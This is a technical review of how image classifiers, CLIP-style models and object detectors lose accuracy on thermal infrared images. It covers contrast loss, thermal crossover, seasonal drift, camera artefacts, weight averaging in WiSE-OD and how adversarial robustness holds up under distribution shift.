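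How much this lowers a classifier's accuracy depends on whether networks rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that these networks favour texture. Its experiments suppress one kind of feature at a time instead of forcing a choice between two. They show no inherent texture bias but a strong reliance on local shape, meaning short stretches of contour such as the curve of an ear. However, suppressing texture or shape does not remove it completely.

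Even a large, sharp thermal image should be hard to classify if texture matters most, but fairly easy if local shape does. In the second case, the loss of accuracy should come from small or blurred images. The 2025 paper also found that models for remote sensing depend strongly on texture, unlike models for ordinary photographs. A model trained on aerial photographs may therefore lose more accuracy on images from a drone's thermal camera than a model trained on street-level photographs loses on images from a car's.

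Low contrast can also reduce accuracy because a network's weights and thresholds are fixed after training, so a faint edge may produce a response too weak to affect later layers. The fine-tuned detector that scored zero on LLVIP under severe contrast loss is an extreme example. Morris and colleagues found that brightness varied much less in infrared images than in visible ones, and that normalising the images brought the two closer but added significant noise. Stretching the contrast amplifies noise along with the signal. Goodall (2014), in *Tasking on natural statistics of infrared images*, also regards LWIR images as broadly similar to visible ones but studies distortions specific to them. Blur is harder to undo than low contrast because it removes the short contours.

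Reversed brightness leaves contours in place but changes which side is brighter. A filter tuned to a dark shape on a light background responds with the opposite sign to a light shape on a dark one, and later layers may treat this as a different feature. *HalluciDet* (Medeiros, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2023) tested person detectors trained on the visible images of LLVIP and FLIR on the infrared images of the same datasets. It reports that simple steps such as inverting the infrared pixels and copying them into three channels improved detection significantly. The training and test scenes came from the same places, so the sensor was the main difference. However, this is an older result for people, who are usually warmer than their surroundings at night. Inverting the image could make a cold parked car harder to recognise.

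The remaining difference is that some thermal patterns have no visible counterpart. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists engine heat, thermal reflections, differences in how materials hold heat, and traces of earlier weather. Morris and colleagues observed that all but the thinnest glass blocked infrared, that matt tarmac could reflect it like a mirror, and that hot fingerprints lasted several seconds after the finger had gone. A network trained on visible images has no features specifically for such patterns and may respond to them as if they were paint, shadows or solid objects.

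### When the same picture implies a different class

These differences fall into two groups that need different treatment. In a covariate shift, the images change but their relation to the classes does not. A thermal image of a bus is grey, smooth and faint, but someone who mistook it for a photograph taken in fog would still correctly call it a bus. In a concept shift, the same image implies a different class. Suppose a classifier labels parking bays as occupied or empty. In a photograph, a bright, car-shaped patch on the tarmac is probably a pale car. In a thermal image, the same patch may be an empty bay that is still warm from a car that has just left.

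Image preparation can reduce a covariate shift by making thermal images look more like the training photographs. It can't correct a concept shift, and could make one worse by making a warm patch of empty tarmac look more like a car. A model can learn that such a patch may be empty only from thermal examples or another source of knowledge about heat. Most images in the common road datasets show ordinary vehicles and people with recognisable outlines, so covariate shift probably causes more of the errors there. Inspection and search tasks are more prone to concept shift because the heat itself may determine the label.

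### A ladder from photograph to thermal image

A ladder test could measure how much each difference between visible and thermal images lowers accuracy. The tester takes aligned pairs of visible and thermal images and crops the same objects from both at the same resolution. One classifier, using the same neutral prompts throughout, then labels a series of versions of each visible crop that become steadily more like the thermal one.

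| Version | What changes | What the change in accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | – | Starting point |
| Greyscale photograph | Colour disappears | Reliance on colour |
| Greyscale, contrast and blur matched to thermal | Edges become faint and soft | Reliance on contrast and fine detail |
| The same image, inverted | Bright and dark swap | Reliance on the direction of contrast |
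| Real LWIR image | All remaining differences | Heat patterns, sensor noise, partial reversals and texture loss that blur does not imitate |

The third version is the hardest to make well because a real thermal image loses texture but keeps many of its outlines, while ordinary blur weakens both. Morris and colleagues describe a procedure that might come closer. It splits an image into wavelet coefficients, replaces each with the value at the same percentile of a chosen target distribution, and rebuilds the image. They used a version of it to change the appearance of an infrared image, but the same steps could give a greyscale photograph the brightness differences typical of thermal images.

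Inverting a photograph also only approximates the brightness pattern of a thermal image. The sky is often bright in a photograph and dark in a white-hot image, while a sunlit wall may be bright in both. Part of the accuracy loss from reversed brightness therefore remains in the last step.

The order in which alterations are applied can change how much of the drop in accuracy is attributed to each, because losing one kind of information may matter more once another is gone. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on colour photographs, 88% without colour, 80% with blur and 60% with both. Removing colour first lowers accuracy by 2 points, and blurring then lowers it by 28. Blurring first lowers it by 10 points, and removing colour then lowers it by 20. Both orders are valid, since colour matters little while the shape is clear but helps a great deal once the shape is blurred. Averaging over both orders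 gives 11 points for colour and 19 for blur. With three alterations (colour, blur with contrast, and inversion), there are eight combinations to test and six orders to average. An alteration can also appear harmless if accuracy is already close to guessing, which is called a floor effect.

No published study appears to have tested a classifier at every step from colour to thermal imagery. Geirhos and colleagues tested the step from colour to greyscale, on older networks and easy photographs. *HalluciDet* provides partial evidence at the thermal end, but its inversion result doesn't separate the effect of swapping brightness from that of copying the image into three channels. For CLIP, the segmentation comparison by Wang and colleagues covers colour and thermal images but none of the steps between them. How much each cause contributes to the loss of accuracy is therefore still unknown.

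### Recolouring images and rewording prompts

Adding colour to a thermal image is a popular way to make it look more like the visible-light images a model was trained on. A colour palette adds no information about the scene, so any gain in accuracy must come from presenting the same information in a form the model handles better.

The palette test in *ThermEval*, the benchmark by Shrivastava and colleagues, measures whether vision-language models can recognise an image as thermal, not whether they can identify what it shows. The researchers displayed 1,000 thermal images each from FLIR and LLVIP in greyscale and four colour palettes, and asked the models whether each picture was thermal or RGB (an ordinary colour image). On FLIR, LLaVA-1.5 answered "thermal" for 98% of the images in magma (black through purple and orange to pale yellow), 23% of those in greyscale and 13% of those in spring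 (pink to yellow). Magma resembles the thermal pictures common on the web, while a greyscale thermal image looks more like an old photograph. The largest InternVL 3 model was right every time with every palette.

Every image in the palette test was thermal, so a model that always answered "thermal" would score 100%. BLIP-2 scored 93% on the FLIR images in this test, but only 43% when the test also included ordinary photographs. Adding a description of thermal images to the question raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on the FLIR images from 61% to 98%. The results show that some models judge the type of image by its colours. They do not show whether those colours affect object recognition. The benchmark's people-counting task could have tested that, but it used only greyscale images.

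Mahjourian and Nguyen (2025), in *Vision-Language Models for Infrared Industrial Sensing in Additive Manufacturing Scene Description*, tested recognition on a very narrow task. Their system, VLM-IRIS, uses an unmodified CLIP model to decide whether a printed part is lying on the bed of a 3D printer. A long-wave camera above the printer took 200 images, half with a part and half without. The bed was at about 85 °C in half of the images and about 34 °C, which they call room temperature, in the other half. They cropped each image to the centre and displayed it in greyscale or in the magma or viridis (purple through green to yellow) colour map.

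They also compared using a single sentence for each class with averaging the embeddings of several sentences per class, such as "a thermal image of a bright platform with no blocks or parts".

| Accuracy (%) | Hot bed, one prompt | Hot bed, averaged prompts | Cooler bed, one prompt | Cooler bed, averaged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 70 | 83 | 97 | 99 |
| Magma | 83 | 92 | 92 | 100 |
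| Viridis | 78 | 88 | 93 | 95 |

Averaging the prompts helped in all six comparisons, by 2 to 13 points. But the single prompts may have been a weak baseline, because the researchers chose them for having the highest average similarity to the images. As with captions, high similarity does not mean that a prompt separates the classes well.

The benefit of colour is less certain. Magma beat greyscale by 9 points on the hot bed with averaged prompts, but each was tested on only 100 images. On the cooler bed with one prompt, greyscale beat both colour palettes. The prompts also changed with the palette (the "bright" surface became "orange" for magma and "green-yellow" for viridis), so any difference in accuracy could come from the colours, the wording or both.

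Temperature had a larger effect than colour in several comparisons. With the same camera, model and task, accuracy on greyscale images with averaged prompts was 83% on the hot bed and 99% on the cooler one. Mahjourian and Nguyen attribute the lower accuracy to weaker and more gradual differences between the part and the hot bed. This supports low contrast as a cause of errors, though uneven heat and reflections from the bed may also contribute.

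A perfect score on the cooler bed is little evidence of thermal recognition in general, because there were only two classes, the camera and background stayed the same, and the part usually stood out by its temperature. Subtracting a stored picture of the empty bed might work as well, but the paper compares only versions of CLIP. VLM-IRIS is good evidence that preparation and wording can make a simple, controlled task workable without training, but it gives little reason to expect that they would help CLIP tell a van from a lorry on a thermal camera at night.

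### Is class information missing, or only misaligned with text?

CLIP can misclassify a thermal image because its image embedding lacks enough information to identify the class, or because the embedding has that information but lies closest to the text embedding of the wrong class. In the second case, a small correction could recover much of the accuracy without a better image encoder.

Suppose the change of sensor moves every image embedding u by the same vector d. The similarity to the text embedding vₖ of class k, before dividing by the lengths, becomes

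(u + d) · vₖ = u · vₖ + d · vₖ

The extra term does not depend on the image, so a uniform shift gives each class a fixed advantage or disadvantage. Dividing by the length of the image embedding affects all classes equally, so it does not change their order. The errors should then be mostly misses or mostly false alarms, as they were for VLM-IRIS on the hot bed. With greyscale images and averaged prompts, it missed 17 of the 50 parts but never reported a part on an empty bed. A different threshold might have recovered some of the missed parts. With the Viridis colour map, it missed only one part but raised 11 false alarms.

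Wang and colleagues measured how well CLIP's embeddings separate the classes without using any text. One of their measures, the Fisher ratio, compares the spread between classes with the spread within them:

FR = Σ_c N_c ‖μ_c − μ‖² / Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖xᵢ − μ_c‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of an image, μ_c is the mean of class c, N_c is the number of images in that class and μ is the overall mean. On seven of the eight datasets, CLIP's ratio was between 0.11 and 0.24, so class accounts for only about 10% to 20% of the variation among the embeddings. A low ratio alone does not prove that the embeddings lack class information, because a classifier may need only a few of their 768 dimensions to tell the classes apart.

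The eighth dataset, JU-VNT-T, had a ratio of 1.17, compared with 0.12 for FLIRv1, so its classes form much clearer groups. Yet DIVA, which performs much like CLIP, was far less accurate on JU-VNT-T than on FLIRv1. This suggests that the features separate the classes in JU-VNT-T but are poorly matched to the text. The comparison is rough, because the number of classes affects both measures, and repeated pictures of the same object would form tight groups anyway.

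TMT, a version of CLIP adapted with pairs of infrared and visible images, gives better evidence. It was more accurate than CLIP on JU-VNT-T even though its Fisher ratio there was about 4% lower, most likely because it aligned images better with the text. On the other seven datasets the ratio rose by 21% to 54%, so the original encoder had not separated those classes as well as it could. Both problems therefore seem to occur, in proportions that vary between datasets.

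Wang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property of an image from its fixed CLIP embedding. They took 48 infrared images and made versions with more or less fine detail, and others with changed brightness or contrast. On images held out from training, the probe explained 65% of the variation in the level of detail and 26% of the variation in brightness. CLIP's embeddings therefore reflect how much fine detail a thermal image contains, but the probe did not predict classes, so the result doesn't show whether class information is missing.

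Linear probes could explain much of CLIP's loss of zero-shot accuracy on thermal images. This test would train one linear classifier on CLIP's fixed embeddings of labelled thermal crops and another on those of the matching visible crops, then compare both with zero-shot accuracy. If the thermal probe scored nearly as well as the visible one while zero-shot accuracy was far lower on thermal images, the problem would be the match between image and text embeddings. If the thermal probe also scored poorly, the image embeddings would lack the class information, at least in a form that a simple classifier can use.

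Maheshwari, Karhade and colleagues (2026), in *AnyThermal*, used a similar set-up for other tasks. They started from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and trained a copy to give thermal images features like those of the matching photographs. To estimate depth from thermal images, they kept the encoder fixed and trained the rest of the network. They report that the adapted encoder did better than visible-trained encoders of similar size, which they think miss cues specific to thermal images. This task does not use text, so poor alignment with text cannot explain the difference. But estimating depth requires more geometric detail than naming an object, so a visible-trained encoder's features could be inadequate for depth and still sufficient for classification.

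## What happens when the thermal camera, the weather or the season changes?

A network trained on thermal images can still fail on other thermal images. A surface's temperature depends on the sun, the wind and the time of day, and the camera's corrections change how that temperature appears in the image. Nearly all measurements of these effects are for object detectors rather than classifiers.

### Thermal crossover

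An outdoor surface warms when it takes in more heat than it loses. For one square metre of pavement, the balance is roughly

C · dT/dt = a · S + e · (R − σT⁴) − h · (T − Tₐ) − E − G

The left side is the rate of warming multiplied by the heat capacity C of the surface layer. On the right, a · S is the sunlight absorbed, and e · (R − σT⁴) is the heat radiation received from the sky and surroundings minus the radiation emitted. The air carries off h · (T − Tₐ), where Tₐ is the air temperature. Evaporation removes E, and G flows into the ground below.

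Dark asphalt absorbs more sunlight than white paint and gets warmer, so a road marking can show up in a thermal image on a sunny afternoon and fade after dark, even though the camera records almost no sunlight. A thin car bonnet has a low heat capacity, so it warms within minutes, while thick concrete takes hours and stays warm after sunset. On a clear night the sky radiates little heat back, so a car roof can cool below air temperature.

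Wind raises h, the rate at which each square metre of a surface loses heat per degree it is warmer than the air. Suppose pavement absorbs 600 watts of sunlight per square metre and h is 24 watts per square metre per degree. Ignoring evaporation and heat flow into the ground, the pavement settles 25 degrees above the air temperature, or at 45 °C on a 20 °C day. If a breeze raises h to 40, the pavement settles at 35 °C.

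Rain cools surfaces through evaporation and evens out their temperatures. Puddles also change how much heat the ground reflects and where that heat comes from, as Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues point out in *Seasons in Drift* (2021). Rain and fog absorb part of the radiation before it reaches the camera.

At night, a person with skin at 33 °C is 18 degrees warmer than pavement at 15 °C and appears bright in a white-hot image. The same person appears dark in afternoon sun, when the pavement is at 45 °C, 12 degrees warmer than the skin. The contrast vanishes when the pavement passes through 33 °C, which is called thermal crossover. If the pavement warms by 4 degrees an hour from 15 °C, crossover comes after four and a half hours, and the two temperatures stay within 2 degrees of each other for an hour. Crossover happens again as the pavement cools in the evening. On the breezy afternoon,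 the pavement settles only 2 degrees above skin temperature and may stay there for hours.

People seldom disappear completely, because clothing and skin differ in temperature. A face at 33 °C is brighter than pavement at 29 °C, and a jacket at 25 °C is darker. The person's outline remains visible, but some parts of it are brighter than the background and others are darker. Inverting the image only swaps which parts are bright.

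Crossover also affects drone detection. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, a 2026 benchmark analysis of public LWIR drone datasets and YOLO-family detectors, lists crossover, target size and background among the factors that make detection less reliable. Even the best configurations missed more than 40% of the drones. The choice of training data mattered more than the detector's architecture or size, so a larger network alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

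### Accuracy over a day and across the seasons

For *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov and colleagues recorded one harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, with a fixed LWIR camera over eight months. They kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, totalling 298 hours. Because the camera and the view stayed the same, differences between months come from the weather, the activity in the scene and the camera's own drift.

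The table gives AP50 scores for two person detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, trained on 100 frames from February and tested on 100 frames from each of three other months.

| AP50 (%) | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, frames from one February day | 80.1 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| YOLOv5, frames from all of February | 79.3 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| YOLOv5, all of February plus 100 March frames | 86.9 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
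| Faster R-CNN, frames from one February day | 67.6 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, frames from all of February | 64.0 | 25.6 | 31.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, all of February plus 100 March frames | 69.9 | 39.1 | 33.8 |

Both detectors did far worse in April and August than in January. Air temperature alone doesn't explain this, because scores were about as low in April as in August, even though April averaged only 5 degrees warmer than February and August 17 degrees warmer. April was also the wettest month, with an average humidity of 97%. The researchers saw people and background swap brightness between seasons, as expected from crossover.

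Temperature and humidity correlated most strongly with performance across all the models tested, including some that detect anomalies. For the two person detectors, their correlations with the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) were between 0.26 and 0.46, so either variable alone accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in F1. Wind and rain had little measurable effect, but the 300 test frames may include too little heavy rain to detect an effect.

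In Nikolov and colleagues' detector tests, training on 100 frames from a single day gave higher scores in all three test months than training on 100 frames from the whole of February. These scores do not support their conclusion that sampling from a whole week or month made all the models better and more stable. Adding frames from a week in March did help. The researchers chose that week after an outlier detector had flagged a change in the weather data and in the errors of an image-reconstruction network. But the added frames also doubled the training set, and the January scores rose too, so part of the gain probably came from having more data.

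*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger successor, with more than a million frames and weather records for each clip. Zaben and Islam (2026), in *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, trained a newer detector, YOLOv11m, on this benchmark. They randomly varied the brightness of the training images but not the colour, which has no meaning in a greyscale thermal image. AP50, averaged over the classes, was 61.0% in February, 43.8% in April and 50.5% overall. The detector scored 0.448 on the benchmark's weighted metric, which also accounts for stability, compared with 0.429 for the official baseline.

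The seasonal drop remains even with a better detector and more data. But the low April score only weakly confirms the earlier result, because the two datasets are closely related and one wet spring at one harbour could explain both results. Monthly scores also mix the effect of weather with the effect of what is in view, such as more people standing close together.

The *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (2026) used LTDv2 to score detectors month by month as well as overall, which reveals whether a model does well on average by excelling in winter. Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, try to reduce the variation between months with a detector that has several specialised parts and runs only those suited to an image's appearance. They report higher peak accuracy and more consistent rankings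 from month to month than with single larger models.

In an older and shorter experiment, Westing, Borghetti and colleagues (2019) imaged nine materials throughout one day (*Analysis of long-wave infrared hyperspectral classification performance across changing scene illumination*). They used a hyperspectral camera, which measures many narrow wavelength bands at each pixel, and the classifiers identified the material at each pixel rather than the object in the image. They compared a support vector machine, an ordinary feedforward network and a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters along the spectrum. The convolutional network performed much better than the other two on data unlike its training data.

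A likely reason is that heating a material raises its whole spectrum, while dips caused by its emissivity stay at the same wavelengths, where a sliding filter can find them. An ordinary thermal camera records only one value per pixel and cannot separate temperature from emissivity, so the result is weak evidence about object classifiers. The more recent *Target Detection with LWIR Hyperspectral Scene Transfer Based on Deep Learning* instead uses a generative network to convert a scene to how it would look at a reference air temperature.

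### Changes inside the camera

The image can also change while the scene stays the same. Fixed-pattern noise is the unevenness that remains after non-uniformity correction, often as faint stripes. Averaging several frames reduces random noise, which varies from frame to frame, but not fixed-pattern noise. A network may respond to a stripe as if it were an edge.

Many uncooled cameras renew the correction by briefly closing a shutter and adjusting each pixel so that the shutter's surface looks uniform. These per-pixel offsets drift as the camera warms or cools, and the image changes abruptly at the next closure. The 2026 RWS workshop on real-world surveillance, which hosted the thermal drift challenge, lists recalibration, temperature swings and weather as problems for deployed detectors.

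Automatic gain control (AGC) can make these faults more visible. A stripe that differs from its neighbours by the equivalent of 0.1 °C will differ by 0.6 grey levels if the scene spans 40 °C, but by 5 grey levels if the scene spans only 5 °C. Fog can therefore reduce the real contrast and make the stripes more visible at the same time.

Automatic gain control also brightens a jacket when a patch of cold, clear sky enters the frame, whereas a hot exhaust pipe darkens it. If the rest of the scene runs from 10 to 30 °C, sky at −30 °C raises a 20 °C jacket from grey level 128 to about 213 and reduces contrast in the rest of the scene to a third. But if everything warms by the same amount, a simple minimum-to-maximum stretch removes the change completely.

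### Testing detectors on corrupted thermal images

For *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros and colleagues built LLVIP-C and FLIR-C, corrupted versions of LLVIP and FLIR. They used 14 of the 15 corruptions in the standard photographic set, leaving out glass blur because it lacked a fast implementation. They tested three detectors on both sets, all starting from weights trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object.

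The table compares four versions of each detector. "Photographs only" is the unchanged COCO detector. Training on thermal images updated every weight in the "fine-tuned" version. In the "head only" version, it updated just the last layers, which output the boxes and labels, and left the feature-extracting backbone fixed. WiSE-OD combines the photographs-only and fine-tuned versions.

| Average AP50 over 14 corruptions (%) | Photographs only | Fine-tuned | Head only | WiSE-OD |
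|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP-C, Faster R-CNN | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| LLVIP-C, FCOS | 36.1 | 61.2 | 63.9 | 76.5 |
| LLVIP-C, RetinaNet | 37.5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| FLIR-C, Faster R-CNN | 33.7 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 50.5 |
| FLIR-C, FCOS | 28.9 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 47.1 |
| FLIR-C, RetinaNet | 28.3 | 42.7 | 36.7 | 45.4 |

Medeiros and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often damages robustness because the model loses broader knowledge from pre-training as it adapts to its new task. Every fine-tuned detector beat its original on average, but fine-tuning did reduce accuracy under particular corruptions. On LLVIP, fine-tuning raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 71.2% to 93.7% on clean images, but lowered it from 33.7% to 13.5% under snow, from 41.8% to 35.4% under added brightness and from 47.5% to zero under reduced contrast.

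A detector can learn to rely on any feature that works on its training images. If nearly every pedestrian in them stands out brightly from the street, it can come to depend on strong contrast and lose the features that picked out faint shapes in photographs. The results for Faster R-CNN fit this explanation well. When only the head was trained, AP50 was less than 2 points lower on clean images than after full fine-tuning, but nearly 15 points higher on corrupted ones, which suggests that changes to the backbone caused most of the loss in robustness. The other two detectors fit the explanation less well, because both were more robust on FLIR-C after full fine-tuning than with a fixed backbone.

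### Averaging the weights of two detectors

WiSE-OD tries to keep the benefits of both kinds of training by averaging the weights:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_visible + λ · θ_thermal

Here θ_visible holds the weights of the detector trained on photographs, θ_thermal those of the fine-tuned one, and λ is the mixing weight. If a connection has a weight of 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second, λ = 0.25 gives it a weight of 0.3. The result is a single network that runs as fast as either original. Averaging works here because the second network started from the first, so their features still largely correspond. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce one that performs badly. Wortsman and colleagues had developed the same idea for classifiers, called WiSE-FT, and tested it on photographs.

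Medeiros and colleagues varied λ in steps of 0.1. These are some of the results for Faster R-CNN:

| Mixing weight λ | LLVIP, clean AP50 (%) | LLVIP-C | FLIR, clean AP50 (%) | FLIR-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (photographs only) | 71.2 | 41.0 | 65.5 | 33.7 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 42.1 |
| 0.3 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 48.7 |
| 0.5 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 82.2 | 50.5 |
| 0.8 | 95.4 | 66.2 | 80.2 | 48.3 |
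| 1 (fine-tuned) | 93.7 | 56.4 | 77.6 | 44.8 |

The averaged detector is better than both originals over a wide range of λ, even on clean images. On LLVIP-C under snow, the originals scored 33.7% and 13.5%, but the averaged detector at λ = 0.3 scored 70.1%.

The best value of λ depends on the fault. Under reduced contrast on LLVIP-C, λ = 0.1 gave 58.4% and λ = 0.5 gave only 10.6%, whereas under pixelation 0.1 gave 42.4% and 0.5 gave 85.1%. Medeiros and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default so that users do not have to tune λ on test conditions they may not know in advance. A second version of the method, which uses the head-only detector, scored within about 2 points of the first, but the paper gives two different descriptions of which detectors it averages.

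### Do photographic corruptions represent thermal faults?

Several of the corruptions imitate events that look different in LWIR. Falling snow is usually white in a photograph, but it tends to be dark in a white-hot image because it is cold. The fog corruption adds a pale, cloudy pattern, while real fog brings the apparent temperature of distant objects closer to that of the air. The brightness corruption raises every pixel by as much as half of the full range, enough to turn everything above mid-grey white. Neither a uniformly warmer scene nor a simple AGC stretch has this effect.

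WiSE-OD looks less impressive in light of these differences. On LLVIP-C, it raised Faster R-CNN's average by 18.7 points over fine-tuning, but snow, frost, fog and brightness account for about 62% of that gain. Over the other ten corruptions, it raised the average from 64.3% to 74.3%.

Reduced contrast is closer to a real camera fault. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's settings, it keeps 30% of the original contrast at severity 2 and only 5% at severity 5. The exhaust pipe leaves 25%, slightly less contrast than severity 2. At severity 2 on FLIR, fine-tuned Faster R-CNN scored only about 2 AP50 points lower than on clean images. A hot object would have to stretch the range of a 20-degree scene to about 400 degrees to leave only 5%, as a flame might. The zero on LLVIP-C therefore shows a risk in rare scenes, and an AGC that ignores the most extreme pixels might prevent it when the hot object is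 small.

Medeiros and colleagues' list also omits the faults most characteristic of thermal cameras, such as fixed-pattern noise, drift between calibrations and AGC error. None of the corruptions reverses the contrast between a person and the ground while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. A more realistic test would add stripes and drifting offsets to raw 14- or 16-bit frames and then apply AGC, but that requires raw data.

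Medeiros and colleagues used M3FD to test four detectors under real conditions. They trained the detectors on its daytime infrared images and tested them on images taken in rain, at night, in fog and indoors. The scores below use the stricter form of mAP.

| mAP on M3FD (%) | Photographs only, all conditions | Fine-tuned, all conditions | WiSE-OD, all conditions | Fine-tuned, night | WiSE-OD, night |
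|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 22.0 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 29.4 | 27.9 |
| FCOS | 20.0 | 34.1 | 35.3 | 27.9 | 21.6 |
| RetinaNet | 22.2 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 27.3 | 25.8 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.4 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 36.6 | 43.7 |

The average gain of 6.3 points that the paper emphasises is for YOLOv8n only. The other three detectors gained between 1.2 and 2.0 points, and all three got worse at night. On AP50, the measure used for the corrupted sets, Faster R-CNN's average rose by only 0.1 points, and the averages for FCOS and RetinaNet fell. For most of the detectors, the large gains on synthetic corruptions therefore did not carry over to these real changes.

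In fog, three of the four detectors trained only on photographs had a higher mAP than their fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning can reduce accuracy in real weather too. At night, the photograph-only version of YOLOv8n scored 31.8%, and those of the other three scored between 7% and 8%. Averaging helped only YOLOv8n at night, which fits the limitation Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge, that the method can gain little from a detector that already performs badly in the given conditions.

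## Does resistance to adversarial attacks survive the move to thermal images?

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to photographs. Researchers know little about how much of that protection remains on thermal images. No published study appears to have measured an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy on both photographs and real LWIR images. The closest study used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered to resemble infrared. A simple theory predicts what should happen, and there is some indirect evidence from tests of hundreds of adversarially trained networks on altered photographs and from work on near-infrared cameras and thermal detectors.

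### Why robust accuracy can fall faster than clean accuracy

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The margin of an image is

m = y · (w · x + b)

The margin is positive if the prediction is correct, and a larger margin leaves more room for error. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the most damaging attack moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Pixel i then lowers it by ε|wᵢ|, so the margin after the attack is

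m′ = m − ε · ‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Adversarial training replaces m with m′ in the loss, so it favours weights that give large margins with a small L1 norm.

An attack can reduce the classifier's margin by at most ε‖w‖₁. This limit depends only on the attack budget ε and the weights w, so it stays the same when the classifier is connected to a different camera. The margin itself depends on the image, and thermal images produce smaller margins. The classifier can therefore lose much of its robust accuracy even though it keeps its adversarially trained weights.

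An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attack lowers every margin by 1. Clean accuracy is the share of margins above 0, and robust accuracy is the share above 1:

clean = Φ( μ / σ ),  robust = Φ( (μ − 1) / σ )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Invented case | Mean margin μ | Spread σ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
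|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Thermal, lower mean margin | 0.8 | 1.0 | 78.8 | 42.1 |
| Thermal, half the contrast | 1.0 | 0.5 | 97.7 | 50.0 |
| Thermal, a quarter of the contrast | 0.5 | 0.25 | 97.7 | 2.3 |

In the second row, the new sensor lowers the mean margin from 2.0 to 0.8. Clean accuracy falls by 19 points and robust accuracy by 42. Many images that the classifier still labels correctly now have margins between 0 and 1, so an attack can make the classifier mislabel them.

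The last two rows are closer to what a camera's automatic gain control (AGC) does. If b is zero and the weights add up to zero, so that overall brightness has no effect, halving the contrast halves every margin. No margin changes sign, so clean accuracy stays at 97.7%. But the attack still lowers each margin by 1, so robust accuracy drops to 50%. At a quarter of the contrast, as in the earlier example of a hot exhaust pipe entering the scene, robust accuracy drops to 2.3%, and a test of clean accuracy alone would not detect the loss.

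The example assumes that the margins keep their bell shape, that the attacker always finds the worst change, and that the budget in grey levels stays the same. The second row also assumes that the spread doesn't change. A neural network behaves roughly like a linear classifier only for small changes around one image, and its effective weights differ from image to image. A new sensor can therefore change both the margin and how much the attack reduces it, and that reduction could become larger or smaller.

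### Robust networks on altered photographs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured how 706 robust networks perform when the photographs change. Most of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The 23 shifts consist of the 15 standard corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, and eight alternative test sets, four for each dataset. The researchers attacked the shifted images with the same kind of attack used to train each network.

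Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks, and by 27 points for the corresponding ImageNet networks. The averages in the paper's introduction are 18 and 24 points because they also include attacks not used in training.

These results provide a check on the bell-curve example. A network's clean and robust accuracy before the shift show how much the attack reduces the margin, in units of the spread. Its clean accuracy after the shift gives the new mean margin. Together, these values predict its robust accuracy after the shift. The table gives this prediction for four CIFAR-10 networks from different parts of the benchmark's ranking.

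| Rank by robust accuracy | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | Robust, before (%) | Robust, after: predicted (%) | Robust, after: measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 95.2 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| 22 | 88.2 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 34.6 | 35.1 |
| 111 | 83.3 | 65.0 | 43.3 | 22.6 | 25.4 |

The predictions are between about 0.5 and 7 points too low, which is close for a model with two classes and no neural network. Smaller margins can therefore explain most of the lost robust accuracy in these four cases. The example also fits another finding by Li and colleagues, that the most robust networks tend to lose the most points. A bell curve is highest in the middle, where most images lie, so the same drop in margin lowers robust accuracy by more points when it starts at 70% than at 43%.

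Whether resistance survived the shift depends on the comparison. The top-ranked network kept 82% of its clean accuracy but only 63% of its robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy on the shifted images, 44.5%, was still far better than that of a network with no protection against attacks. One network in the benchmark, trained to withstand corruptions instead of attacks, had a higher clean accuracy on the shifted images (83.5%) but a robust accuracy of 0.5%.

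The comparison may also explain why sources seem to disagree about how much robustness is lost on unfamiliar kinds of data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained with PGD or a related method, TRADES, kept their robustness on such data. Li and colleagues call the loss severe. Both descriptions could fit a network that falls from 71% to 44% while an unprotected one stays near zero.

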